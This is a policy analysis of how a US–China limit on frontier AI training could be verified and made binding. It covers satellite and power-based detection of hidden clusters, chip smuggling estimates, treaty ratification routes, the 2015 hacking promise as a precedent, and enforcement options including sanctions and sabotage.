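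A running data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, which infrared sensors can detect. Satellites can photograph the construction work and the cooling plant. Grid records would show a heavy load that hardly changes between day and night, but a foreign government would need the utility's help, or a spy, to see them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) also considers the possibility of computing hidden in a secret room at a declared site. Inspectors could look for such a room by comparing the building with its plans.

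People can also reveal secret programmes. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Analysts today could watch for AI researchers who leave their companies and stop publishing, though many companies already publish little. Scher and Thiergart think spies, leaks and whistleblowers could help with detection within a year. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's own journal, argues that AI will make technical spying cheaper but add so much noise and disinformation that human sources will matter more. The CIA recruits human sources, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Intercepted messages might be the best evidence, but intelligence agencies don't publish how often they find what they are looking for.

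### A 42-megawatt example

The cluster of 30,000 H100s that would take 96 days to reach 10²⁶ operations draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts a chip, including cooling and other equipment:

30,000 × 1.4 kW = 42,000 kW = 42 megawatts (MW)

A 42 MW computing cluster uses about one part in 28,000 of China's electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 American cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, so the average mine is nearly twice as big as this cluster. A large aluminium smelter draws several hundred megawatts, so an electricity company would not find a 42 MW customer unusual.

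The largest AI data centres draw around a gigawatt, more than twenty times as much. Their owners need new high-voltage lines or their own power stations, and thousands of builders. These sites are conspicuous enough for Epoch AI to keep a public catalogue of them, using permits, company documents and satellite images.

A 42 MW site is still large enough to detect by satellite. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program that classifies satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed every one below, because of differences in cooling equipment. The table uses their rounder figure of 1 kW per chip, and the training times assume that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second.

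| H100s | Power | Cooling equipment | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations | Time to reach 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers, odd on so small a building | 10 months | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Like a hospital's or a hotel's | 8 years | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 79 years | 10 months |

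Satellites can therefore help detect any single site that could break a limit of 10²⁶ operations within a year. They would help less with MIRI's proposed ceiling of 10²⁴, because a building with a cooling system like a hotel's could break it in a month. A low limit leaves a bigger margin of safety but is much harder to police outside declared sites.

The satellite result comes from one small study, and searching a whole country is harder than sorting a sample. If the program wrongly flagged one in a hundred of 100,000 industrial buildings, analysts would have 1,000 false alarms to check. The study also did not test the program against deliberate concealment. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if owners are trying to hide, nobody can rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, a range that includes the 42 MW cluster.

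### How many chips China has

Published chip counts are usually given in "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s with the same computing speed. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, and attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. They think researchers could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large sites accounts for only 15% of the total.

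Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the best estimate of smuggling, 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two calculations. The first starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors and journalists say smugglers diverted, adjusts for false allegations and undiscovered cases, and gives about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by their likely sales and gives about 700,000. The agreement between them adds only a little confidence, because some of the same chips probably appear in both.

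Most of the uncertainty is about how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that investigators had found about a quarter of all smuggling, but allowed for a range of 10% to 80%. It based this assumption partly on how often authorities detect tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Other estimates are broadly compatible. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) calculates that smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing. On 4 December, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) put the restricted Nvidia chips that had ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts, enough for about 36 clusters of 42 MW.

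Epoch AI's figures imply that China had around 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two estimates of about 2.8 million, which it describes as reliable only to within an order of magnitude. The figures may not cover the same date, but they differ by about 900,000 H100-equivalents, or thirty 42 MW clusters. If China gave American inspectors a list of its chips, they could not tell from public estimates whether it was complete.

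### What the smuggling cases reveal

The largest case concerns Supermicro, an American server maker. According to Epoch AI, US prosecutors accuse several employees of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia-based servers to a front company that passed them on to China. In the indictment, they specifically allege that $510 million worth arrived in April and May 2025. No court has yet tested most of these allegations.

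Nvidia's check of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is a better model for what treaty inspectors would do. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but when Nvidia catalogued the equipment at the company's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The missing 50,000 would more than fill the 42 MW cluster. Their absence may have an innocent explanation, and nobody has proved that they went to China.

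Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said for years that there was no evidence of its advanced chips being smuggled into China. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", as Mollman reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) notes that this was the first time he had acknowledged that advanced Nvidia chips had reached China illegally.

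Huang blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). He also said Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed, which had blocked some attempts to inspect shipments. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is also investigating. So even Nvidia, which made the chips and has all the sales records, could not say whether one of its biggest customers in South-East Asia had smuggled any.

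Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, cited reports in his opening statement that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Even a complete count of the chips inside China would miss that computing, so those countries would have to admit inspectors as well.

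Investigators have other ways to spot missing chips. American authorities have hidden location trackers in some shipments, according to OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*. Kondi's *Covert Compute* (2026) uses Chinese government records, trade data and company registers to identify three likely routes into China, including purchases by universities. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two countries' trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is large, though trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port.

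A secret state programme would be harder to find than smugglers have been, although a large purchase of chips still looks hard to hide forever. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise, and CNAS found 132 listings on three online marketplaces. An army buying for a hidden data centre would not need to advertise. The smuggling cases also took a long time to emerge. The Supermicro indictment came many months after the 2025 deliveries, while a 30,000-chip cluster needs only 96 days for its run.

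### Chips that China makes itself

Nvidia's sales records and foreign customs data don't cover Huawei chips made in China and sold to Chinese buyers. This gap is fairly small for now. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. But analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* think Chinese chips will supply nearly all of China's market. Most of the useful records would then belong to companies that answer to the government under inspection.

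Inspectors could make up for this by visiting the chip factories. Advanced chip plants are enormous and depend on specialised machines, and Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could secretly build one for frontier AI chips today. At the known plants, inspectors would have to count the rejects as well as the finished chips. If a factory tested a million chips and reported that 40% worked when 50% did, 100,000 good chips would be missing from the register. Factory inspections can't account for chips that China made before the agreement. For those, Washington would have to rely on Chinese company records and its own spies.

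### Why the search gets harder

Scher and Thiergart cite a 1.6-fold yearly improvement in chips' computing per watt. Better training methods might also cut the operations needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. The table applies both rates to an ability that now takes 42 MW for 96 days to train. The last column assumes that a register keeps new chips away from the hidden programme, so only its methods improve.

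| Years from now | Power needed with the newest chips | Power needed with today's chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42 MW | 42 MW |
| 1 | 8.8 MW | 14 MW |
| 2 | 1.8 MW | 4.7 MW |
| 3 | 0.4 MW | 1.6 MW |

The site shrinks below 10 MW, where satellite detection stops being reliable, after about 11 months with new chips and about 16 months with old ones. By this measure, keeping new hardware out of a hidden programme adds only about five months, though old chips also break down and the programme could not replace them. Slowing progress in training methods, as MIRI's draft treaty aims to do, would help more.

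Developers are also getting better at training one model across several sites, none of which has to be very large. Spreading the work slows training, creates network traffic between the sites and means more people know about it. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that a combination of detection methods would make such an operation highly unlikely to stay secret. However, MIRI is defending its own treaty proposal, and no one has tried the combination against a real opponent.

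Open-weight models also make detection harder, because a hidden programme can start from a published model and skip the initial training, which is the most conspicuous part of the work. AI may eventually help conceal such programmes too. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* simulates a similar problem in secret nuclear weapons programmes, where AI steadily improves the technology for building weapons but detection improves only in occasional steps. It warns that detection may no longer be enough unless governments also control the technology itself.

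### Published odds of discovery

The most detailed estimates come from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario in which the world delays superintelligence until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the group thinks the United States and China could track down 98.5% of existing chips, because most are in giant data centres and the rest can be traced through customer records. The remaining 1.5% of 20.2 million chips would be about 300,000, as many as in ten of the 42 MW clusters.

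The forecasters also estimate, with 80% confidence, that a deliberate Chinese effort beginning a year before the deal could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This assumes that both governments are competent. In one branch of the scenario, a hidden project has about 500,000 of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents and needs more than a decade to reach superintelligence. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, admits that the team had different intuitions about hidden projects and remains very uncertain.

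Nuclear cases are a rough guide to how long it takes to discover a secret facility. Syria began a secret reactor around 2001, and Israel identified it only in about 2007. Iran had been working on its underground enrichment plant at Fordow for roughly three years when Western leaders exposed it in September 2009, although their intelligence agencies had known about it for some time. Data centres can be built much faster. In 2024 xAI got a cluster of 100,000 chips running in 122 days, in an existing factory building.

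### How good detection has to be

According to War on the Rocks, the test-ban negotiators' rival figures of three and eight inspections a year were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not figures from seismologists. In later arms control, the usual American standard, which Paul Nitze gave the Senate in 1988, was that verification is good enough if it would reveal a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the cheater any benefit. Nuclear inspectors work to a similar standard. For example, they aim to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of separated plutonium within about a month.

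For AI, the equivalent might be discovering a cluster of 30,000 chips before it finishes training a model. The table shows how much the available time matters, assuming the chance of discovery is the same every month. The monthly chances are invented.

| Chance each month | Within 3 months | Within 1 year | Within 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 46% | 71% |
| 10% | 27% | 72% | 92% |
| 20% | 49% | 93% | 99.5% |

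In the simple racing game, cheating stopped being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery passed one-third, or 89% if winning alone was worth much more. Agencies with a 10% chance of detection each month would fall short of even the lower threshold if they had only the three months of the training run. They would pass both thresholds if they had two years because the cheater first had to collect chips, build the site and recruit staff, so they should look hardest for these preparations. This calculation somewhat overstates the chance of detection, since a site that has escaped notice for a year is probably well hidden and less likely than average to be found in the next month.

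Sceptics reply that nuclear standards are too lenient for superintelligence. A country that hides a few warheads gains some advantage, but its rival still has an arsenal. A secret superintelligence might give its builder complete dominance or destroy both countries, so sceptics consider an 8% chance of missing the programme far too high. Without an agreement, however, both countries can build such systems openly.

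A suspicious building also does not prove a violation. In 1998 American intelligence suspected that North Korea was hiding a nuclear facility under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. Inspectors went in the following year, after months of bargaining, and found empty tunnels. An AI agreement would need a quick way to visit suspect sites, including military ones, and both governments would have to expect some embarrassing mistakes.

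### Whether there would be time if AI speeds up

A hidden project in *AI 2040* needs more than ten years because it has so little computing power. That assumption is sensible if progress depends mainly on computing, and even slow detection would then probably be fast enough. But in about half of Tadepalli's simulations, progress kept accelerating with no additional chips. In that case, a hidden programme that started with very capable models might need only months, and an investigation as slow as the Supermicro case would come too late.

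The time available to respond to a violation therefore depends heavily on how capable AI is when the agreement begins. While building a dangerous model still takes tens of thousands of chips and a large staff, the two governments would probably have time to discover a serious violation and react. Once AI running on a modest cluster can do the research without people, they probably would not have time, and a safe agreement would have to prevent anyone from assembling such a cluster.

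The rapid growth in chip sales is a good reason to start registering chips before anyone agrees on a limit. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, chips sold over the next twelve months will make up about 60% of all the AI computing power sold up to the end of that period. A register started now by the two governments would cover those chips, but if they waited a year, inspectors would have to search for them as well as for the chips sold earlier.

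## Making a commitment binding and keeping it in force

If Trump and Xi signed a ceiling on AI training, OpenAI and DeepSeek would have no legal duty to obey it, and either leader could probably abandon it later. Each country has its own procedure for making a signed agreement legally binding.

### How the United States commits itself

International lawyers call any binding agreement between states a treaty. Americans use the word only for agreements approved by two-thirds of the senators present, and call other binding ones executive agreements. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023) cites an estimate that executive agreements make up more than 90% of the binding agreements the United States makes with other states.

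| Route | Who must agree | Binding under international law? | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of senators present, then the president | Yes | In practice, the president |
| Executive agreement with Congress's approval | Majorities in both houses and the president | Yes | Usually the president, unless Congress has restricted this |
| Executive agreement on the president's own authority | The president | Yes | The president |
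| Political commitment | The president | No | The president |

An AI treaty would start with few declared supporters in the Senate. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports that 17 Democratic senators urged Trump to seek common rules with China for testing advanced AI and to consider a mutual pause. If every senator is present, a treaty needs 67 votes, and neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s.

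A president can't always avoid Congress by choosing an executive agreement. Under a 1961 arms-control law, the executive generally may not commit the country to limiting its forces or armaments in a militarily significant way without a treaty or an act of Congress. It is unclear whether the law covers limits on commercial training runs. A president could argue that a language model is not an armament, and opponents could cite officials who have said that AI will decide the next war.

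Approval by both houses of Congress may be the most realistic route. Congress used it in 1972 for a five-year freeze on missile launchers, meant to last until negotiators finished a permanent treaty. A temporary AI ceiling could follow the same pattern. It would need a majority in the House and usually 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, rather than the 67 needed for a treaty. However, the Senate has since declared, when approving several arms-control treaties, that it will consider such limits only as treaties.

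A treaty is much harder to enter than the alternatives but only slightly harder to leave. Presidents have withdrawn from treaties on their own for most of the past century, and courts have dismissed lawsuits by members of Congress who tried to stop them. Congress had required 120 days' notice before any withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty on surveillance flights, but in 2020 the Justice Department concluded that this requirement was unconstitutional. The main advantage of a treaty is therefore political, because a president who withdrew would have to explain the decision to many senators who had voted for the treaty.

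### China's procedure and the party's decision

Under China's 1990 treaty law, the State Council negotiates and concludes agreements. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which acts for the legislature between its annual sessions, decides whether to ratify important ones. These include those that conflict with Chinese law and those that the parties have agreed to ratify, so Washington could secure a vote by asking for a ratification clause. The State Council can approve many lesser agreements itself.

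The real decision would probably come before the vote. The NPC Standing Committee's work report (2023) counted decisions on 14 treaties and important agreements in a year. Officials must report any treaty touching vital national interests to the party's Central Committee before concluding it, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out regulations on concluding treaties* (2022). The Foreign Relations Law also puts foreign affairs under the party's "centralized and unified leadership", in China Briefing's translation (2023). A limit on frontier AI would therefore need Xi's approval long before it reached the legislature.

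China's procedure for leaving a treaty is the same as for joining one, which is formally stricter than American practice. But as long as one leader dominates all the bodies involved, he can withdraw China from a treaty about as easily as he brought it in.

The 1990 law also makes the Chinese and foreign-language texts of a bilateral treaty equally authentic. If one text had "SI" where the other had "AI", neither would prevail, and the parties could argue for years about what they had agreed to limit. They could avoid this by defining the term in the treaty, or by agreeing that a version in a third language prevails.

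Neither country has yet taken an AI limit through these procedures, so the routes below are informed guesses.

| Commitment | Probable American route | Probable Chinese route | How a later leader could leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Political commitment or executive agreement | A ministry or the State Council | Stop answering |
| Pledge on military AI | Political commitment, or a treaty or act of Congress if binding | Party leadership, then the Standing Committee if binding | Ignore it, perhaps secretly |
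| Notice of large training runs | Executive agreement, with a law to make companies report | State Council, or the Standing Committee if Chinese law conflicts | End the agreement, though the reporting law would remain |
| Ceiling on training, or a ban on superintelligence | Treaty or approval by both houses, with a law to enforce it | Central Committee, then the Standing Committee | Give formal notice and wait |

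### Binding the laboratories

A treaty binds states, but private companies usually aren't bound until a domestic law implements it. ASIL's *International Agreements and U.S. Law* explains that American courts apply an international agreement as law only if it is "self-executing", meaning it can take effect without further legislation, or if another law implements it. A ceiling with inspections and criminal penalties would almost certainly need an act of Congress. That act would also be the most durable part of the arrangement, because a president acting alone can withdraw from a treaty but can't repeal a law.

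For example, the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, and in October 1998 Congress made it a crime for anyone in the United States to develop chemical weapons and gave international inspectors access to private plants. But Congress let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. If the United States and China kept the same right for data centres, each could keep inspectors out of the sites the other most wanted to see.

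As of December 2026, the United States has no federal law that requires a licence to train a frontier model or caps training compute. Export controls can stop chips from leaving the country, but they don't limit what an American company trains at home. The Biden administration used the Defense Production Act to make developers report large training runs. Using the Act to halt those runs would be a much bigger step, and companies would challenge it in court. They could also fight a ban on publishing model weights as a restriction on speech, since American courts have accepted that computer code can be protected speech.

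China has no such law either, and its chatbot rules exempt models that a company uses only internally. But the government can stop a company informally, for example through its influence over loans, land and electricity, and it could probably halt a training run with a phone call. An unwritten order is little use to a treaty partner, though, because Washington couldn't read it or tell when Beijing had withdrawn it. China has written the kind of rule a treaty would need in its regulations on nuclear materials and nuclear exports, which appear in a list published by China Daily.

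### What happened to the 2015 promise on hacking

The closest precedent for a non-binding US–China limit is the promise Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made in September 2015 that neither government would hack companies to steal secrets for its own businesses, or knowingly support such theft. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, they also agreed to help with each other's cybercrime investigations and to set up a hotline and two high-level working groups. Spying for national security remained acceptable. Burke (2021), in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm*, notes that no Chinese leader had previously recognised the American distinction between commercial and national security spying.

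The number of known break-ins did fall. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by an American security company, covers 72 hacking groups that the company suspected of working in China or for the Chinese state. The Cipher Brief reports more than 60 active operations in 2013, just over 30 by early 2015, about two dozen before the deal and a "relative handful" after it. If a handful means five, roughly two-thirds of the fall came before either leader had promised anything.

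FireEye's analysts dated the start of the decline to mid-2014 and suggested several causes. Xi was centralising the army's hacking units and punishing officers who used state resources for private gain. Security companies had published detailed evidence against Chinese hackers. In May 2014, the United States had charged five Chinese officers, and by the summer of 2015 it was preparing sanctions. Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, told Fortune (2016) that all of these had contributed.

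Some of the fall may also not be real, because FireEye could count only the intrusions it saw. The Council on Foreign Relations said the hackers might have become stealthier or found other targets. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, reported that Chinese attacks on Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in early 2016. FireEye still saw 13 Chinese groups break into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between the deal and June 2016.

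In November 2018 a senior official at the National Security Agency said that China was violating the promise. The next month the Justice Department charged two men with hacking dozens of technology companies in association with China's Ministry of State Security. Beijing denied the accusations. Burke suggests that Xi may have seen the promise as a personal commitment to Obama that ended when Trump took office. The two leaders had never defined the line between commercial and security spying, so Chinese officials could classify the theft of almost any useful technology as security spying.

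The promise probably sped up a decline that was already under way, and American threats seem to have contributed a lot to both the promise and the decline. This is moderately encouraging for a political commitment on AI, but such a commitment would be harder to monitor. Lawfare argues that security companies encouraged compliance by publishing evidence that attacks were falling. A hacked company has records of the break-in and a reason to hire investigators, whereas a secret training run has no victim to report it.

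### Clauses that affect how long a limit lasts

**Entry into force.** A two-country treaty can take effect as soon as each government tells the other that it has completed its domestic procedure. Negotiators should be wary of making it wait for a long list of other countries to ratify it, a requirement that has kept the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty out of force. Even a short wait is dangerous, because developers would hurry to finish large training runs before the ceiling applied. The governments could reduce this risk by making a political commitment to freeze the size of training runs from the day they sign.

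**Disputed findings.** If both countries have to agree that a violation has occurred, the accused country can block the finding. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Russia denied it, and the argument continued until the United States left the treaty in 2019. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule for inspections. If a country requests an inspection of a suspect site, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes against it within 12 hours. A two-country agreement has no such council, so it would need neutral experts to settle disputes and a short deadline.

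**Updating the threshold.** If lowering a compute ceiling took two years of ratification, and training methods became three times as efficient each year, the ceiling would be nine times too high by the time the change took effect. Under the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying gases, two-thirds of the parties can tighten existing limits for everyone without ratification. Copying this would take careful drafting, because in 2006 an American appeals court held that certain later decisions by the protocol's parties were not law that US courts could enforce. China's 1990 law also requires amendments to follow the same procedure as the original treaty. The treaty should therefore define a new threshold as an application of the existing rule, and each country's law should require its regulator to adopt it.

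Nuclear treaties usually require three or six months' notice of withdrawal. A site with 100,000 H100s could perform more than 10²⁶ operations in 29 days, so a government that had prepared secretly during the notice period could have a new model a month after leaving. A year's notice would be safer, with inspections continuing until the last day. The treaty should also restart the notice period if a government suspends its withdrawal and later decides to leave. North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993 with one day left, and in 2003 it claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice.

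**Responses to a breach.** If the only penalty is ending the agreement, governments will ignore small violations, and a cheater can commit many of them. A treaty could instead match each response to the breach:

| Breach | Possible response |
|---|---|
| A late or incomplete report | Explanation within a week and an extra inspection |
| Chips missing from the register | Visits to suspect sites and no new chip licences |
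| Inspectors refused entry | Suspension of chip deliveries |
| A confirmed prohibited run | The other country may train a model of the same size, or leave |

### Sanctions, resumption and sabotage

Sanctions are the most familiar penalty, and threatening them seems to have worked in 2015. But sanctions are expensive for both sides when the target is as large as China or the United States. The Associated Press reports that China answered American tariffs in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics.

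The simple racing game also shows that sanctions stop working when the gain from cheating is large enough. In that game, racing alone was worth 4 and a mutual limit 3. If a cheater has a 50% chance of being caught, and we ignore the risk of disaster, a sanction must reduce the cheater's payoff by more than 2 to deter it. If racing alone is worth 20, the sanction must reduce the payoff by more than 34. Few sanctions would deter a government that thought superintelligence would give it control of the world.

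The threat to resume development is easier to believe, because the injured country would only be doing what it wanted to do anyway. It imposes no burden until a country carries it out, and both countries would keep their chips and staff. But resuming is useless if the cheater has already built superintelligence, and it would bring back the race that the agreement was meant to prevent.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a more aggressive approach, which they called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one country appeared close to dominating through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin by spying and secretly spoiling a training run, then launch cyberattacks on power supplies or cooling systems, and finally bomb the data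 centre. The three thought that states could already do much of this, and that knowing it would deter every country from seeking dominance.

The analogy between nuclear deterrence and threats to sabotage AI projects is weak. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but nobody has defined the point at which an AI project becomes threatening enough to sabotage. Rivals may also miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one by mistake. Sabotage may only delay a project, because developers can keep copies of a model elsewhere. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, but Iran soon replaced them. A missile attack on a data centre in Virginia could start a war between nuclear powers.

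Supporters can plausibly reply that governments will consider sabotage whether or not anyone writes a theory about it, and that the threat of it makes an agreement more attractive. But the threat would also damage the agreement. A country that expected sabotage would hide and scatter its data centres, and would see a register of declared sites as a list of targets. The two governments could reduce this problem by promising not to attack declared sites while inspectors have access to them. Sabotage would then threaten only undeclared sites, which are the hardest to find.

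### Other countries and published weights

A deal between the two countries could hold for a few years, because their companies own most of the world's AI chips. It would then start to fail as training needed less computation. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, in a little over four years a thousand H100s could produce in a month an ability that now takes 10²⁶ operations to train. A medium-sized company in a country outside the agreement could afford that many chips.

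Published model weights would shorten this period, and no treaty can undo their release. The two governments could only stop their own developers from publishing stronger models and control the large clusters that others would need to improve the published ones much further. They would also have to stop American and Chinese companies from moving their training abroad.

The 2015 US–China promise on hacking spread quickly. China made a similar deal with Britain a month later, and in November the G20 countries adopted almost the same wording. Burke doubts that the G20 would have done so without the US–China deal. But the promise required little of those countries. To get others to join an AI limit, the US and China would need to offer something in return, such as access to chips and to useful, less powerful models.

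They could also refuse to sell chips to countries that stayed out. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in the gases it controlled with countries that hadn't joined, which gave those countries a strong reason to join. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would have to cooperate, because their companies make the chips, the memory and the manufacturing equipment. Many of the countries attracted by China's new AI organisation would object to a club that two powers had designed for themselves. They would be more likely to accept it if they had a vote on changes to the rules and if the limits on the two founders were at least as strict as those on everyone else.

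### Starting small or banning at once

The case for starting with the incident channel is that neither country is ready for anything larger. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) treats a joint slowdown as unlikely, though not impossible. A channel would let officials learn whether the other side answers quickly and honestly. They could next notify each other of large training runs, then test inspections on a small cluster, and only then agree on a ceiling. Each step would give sceptics in Congress and the Chinese Communist Party evidence, and an early failure would do little harm.

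Those who want an immediate ban answer that AI will keep advancing while governments negotiate. The first nuclear test ban took five years from the experts' first conference, and five years could be too long at the current rate of AI progress. Every month there are more chips for inspectors to find and more companies that a ban would hurt. Governments may also be alarmed enough to act only once, after a serious accident, and could waste that opportunity on a minor measure such as a better hotline.

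An immediate ban would probably have to rely on trust, because the tools for checking it at full scale don't exist and Congress has passed no law to enforce it. But each government would suspect the other from the first day, and if the ban collapsed, the idea of a ban could be discredited for years. A temporary halt to the largest training runs is more realistic, because they are the easiest to detect.

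The ozone agreements suggest that a staged route can be fast. In 1985 governments signed a framework convention that required no cuts. Two years later they agreed in Montreal to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying gases, and in 1990 they agreed to stop using them. Climate diplomacy also began with a framework convention, in 1992, but the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, and worldwide emissions kept rising. The ozone negotiators had a narrower problem, and the chemical industry was developing substitutes. AI companies have no substitute for superintelligence to sell, although less powerful AI may be profitable enough for many of them.

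A staged agreement on AI would therefore need dates. The two governments could promise to open the channel within three months, register new chips within six, and complete a joint inspection trial within a year. Registration should not wait until the channel has been shown to work. If a deadline passed without an explanation or a new date, outsiders could reasonably conclude that the process had stalled.
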